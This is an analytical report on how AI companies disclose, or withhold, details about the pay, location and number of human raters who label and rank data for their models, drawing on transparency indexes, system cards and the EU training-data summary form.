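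**Meta** tested the people who wrote example replies for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics. Chalkidis could not tell whether the people who ranked answers took the same tests, and found no figures for their number or background. For Llama 3, Meta reported that raters could also edit the winning answer, so some prompts had three ranked answers, with the edited answer first, the original winner second and the loser third. For Llama 4, it mentioned only "human-generated data from our vendors", combined with synthetic data.

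Google said that, for Gemini, it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", which may or may not include preference rankings. For Gemma, it said little more than that human raters had supplied pairs of preferences.

**Alibaba** listed six criteria for labelling Qwen 2.5's data, including truthfulness, conciseness and avoiding bias, but gave no information about who applied them.

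Incomplete disclosure can mislead even a careful reader. Chalkidis, for example, treats the ethnicity and nationality figures from the survey of InstructGPT's labellers as if they showed where the labellers lived.

### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclosed adequately. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Scores may have fallen partly because the team rewrote the list and set a higher standard for several items.

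Companies also cooperated less. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports, and the Index team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's (full list in Stanford CRFM, 2025). This December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

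One of the 100 items, "data laborer practices", covers the people behind a company's five largest sources of human-generated data. For each source, the company has to state the workers' pay, name every country where at least 25% of them are, and describe any protections. The Index team's sample answer, for an imaginary company, describes an American team earning $20 an hour and a Kenyan vendor whose workers earn 15,000 shillings a month, with protections for those who handle toxic material.

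A company can also earn the point without giving any of these details, as IBM did by reporting that it had acquired no new human-generated data for its Granite models. But Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM used other developers' models, including Mixtral and Phi, to write training examples, some of which were meant to make Granite harmless. If those models had learned from human raters, the raters' judgements could have influenced Granite indirectly. IBM also licensed data from "Scale", presumably the labelling company Scale AI, whose workers may have produced some of it.

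The Index scores each company's flagship model, so it can miss the people who label harm for a separate classifier. IBM published details about Granite Guardian's raters, but these did not count because the Index scored a different IBM model.

Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, earned the point by saying it was "not aware" of its suppliers' labour practices, an answer the scoring rules explicitly allow. It apparently did not know what its raters earned or where they lived. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company used 20 million pairs of alignment data. Writer said that annotators received detailed training and feedback, then ranked answers for DPO by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with the user's intent.

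Anthropic got no point, although it disclosed more about labour protections than Writer did. Its vendors must follow wellbeing standards, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* contains no information on pay. Anthropic also got no point for instructions, because the Index team could not tell whether it still used the ones it published in 2022.

OpenAI also received no points. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the company's sources of human data, instructions and labour practices as "Not disclosed".

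A point on this item therefore doesn't mean that outsiders can identify a rater pool. The 25% rule could also hide a pool spread across many countries. No nationality reached 25% in the survey of InstructGPT's contractors, so if they had all lived in their home countries, OpenAI could have met the rule without naming any country.

### System cards

In the system card it published with Claude 4 to describe the model's training and safety tests, Anthropic lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and safe workplaces.

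ConductAtlas, a regulatory analysis site, reproduces a nearly identical statement from the card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026. For Claude 4, Anthropic referred readers to its Inbound Services Agreement, which is on its website. For Opus 4.8, it refers them to "our procurement contracts", which may contain the same terms but are harder to look up.

These statements describe commitments, not what happened. Anthropic's stated minimum of $16 an hour would rule out Sama's rates, but pools earning $16 and $150 an hour would both meet it.

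OpenAI's wording is even broader. It said in the o3 system card that the training data included information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and it described GPT-5.6 in similar terms in 2026. "Human trainers" could mean people who write replies, rank answers or label harm, so the phrase covers both of the pools that the claim distinguishes.

Google is slightly more specific about the task. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* includes the company's statement that it used human preference data in the later training of Gemini 2.5. This confirms that training still used people's rankings, but it does not identify the raters.

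The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a rare figure for the scale of contractor work. Anthropic's two sets of comparisons in 2022 totalled about 162,000. A chat is not the same unit as a comparison, and some of the contractors may not have been raters. Still, people outside the company appear to do a great deal of work with its models.

### The European Union's form

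The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) shows how little developers must disclose about raters. The form has separate parts for public datasets, private data from third parties, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but work by paid raters falls under "other sources of data", where the developer writes a short description.

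In its form for GPT-5.2, OpenAI wrote that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks. It said, for example, that it had worked with "experienced professionals" on data representing real-world office and professional work. The form has no field for the number of people, their country, their pay or the vendor's name. OpenAI did not mention preference rankings or harm labels, so a reader cannot tell whether people supplied either for this model.

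The form requires more detail about machines than about workers. OpenAI had to name its web crawler, GPTBot, and any models on the market that it had used to generate synthetic data, and it listed GPT-5, its o-series and the GPT-4 family. The public can therefore learn which models generated some of the training examples, but not which companies' workers wrote or judged others.

This summary would probably not cover a separate safety classifier, because it includes only data used to train the named model. A developer that bought harm labels solely for such a classifier could complete the summary accurately without mentioning them.

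### Trade secrets and other reasons

Anthropic says the details of its human-data sources are proprietary and that it withholds them to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This argument is most convincing for the instructions given to raters, because a rival could learn from them what behaviour a company is working on and how it defines a good answer. It is less convincing for the names of vendors, since rivals already use some of the same ones, such as Mercor.

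Publishing exact pay could help rivals outbid a company for scarce specialists. Publishing a broad pay range would reduce that risk and still show whether harm raters and preference raters belonged to different labour tiers.

Anthropic also argues that naming its sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". The same could be true of publishing raters' countries. This would not in itself raise raters' pay, but researchers would at least know which labour pools to compare.

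Privacy is a more serious concern for small pools. Some nationalities in the InstructGPT survey probably had only one respondent, whom colleagues could easily recognise. A company can avoid this by combining small groups into regions, or by giving ranges instead of exact shares.

Some developers may not know who their raters are, as Writer said of its suppliers. Subcontracting, as in GlobalLogic's work for Google, makes this plausible. However, a developer's contracts could require suppliers to report raters' pay and location, much as Anthropic's already include its wellbeing standards.

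Chalkidis suggests three further explanations for this lack of disclosure. Companies now write mainly about reasoning, images and agents. Their methods for collecting human feedback may also have changed too little to seem worth describing, and models now produce much of the data. If the last explanation is the main one, companies could help by saying so. For example, if a company disclosed that people supplied only 2% of a model's preference rankings, that would show that those people's values had little direct influence on the model.

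### What fuller reporting could look like

Some of the same companies already report much more about the people who annotated their research datasets. For Community Alignment, Meta published the number of annotators, their countries and the range of their hourly pay. For DICES, Google's researchers published individual ratings and the raters' demographic details, so outsiders can study disagreement among raters instead of relying on the company's summary.

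These datasets show that such reporting is practical, but they can't substitute for the data used to train a commercial chatbot. Chalkidis makes a similar point about Nvidia's open HelpSteer datasets, since nobody outside the major developers knows how closely those datasets resemble the private ones.

A useful disclosure for a commercial model could be short. Suppose a developer reported that 120 people in Kenya, earning about $3 an hour, had labelled texts for harm, with three votes per text, and that 300 Americans, earning about $35 an hour, had each ranked answers alone. Researchers could recruit two similar pools, give both the same texts and answers, and measure how far their judgements differed. They would also need the original instructions. To find out whether the differences affected what the model learned, they would have to train models on each pool's labels.

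The raters themselves could help check what a company reports. Partnership on AI's *Workers Participating in Transparency* argues that workers should take part in transparency, as well as being a subject of it and an audience for it. Google says it follows the non-profit's guidance on buying data work. In Sama's work for OpenAI, for example, employees reported much higher targets than Sama did, so a report written by Sama alone would have given readers much less reason to suspect that haste had affected the labels.
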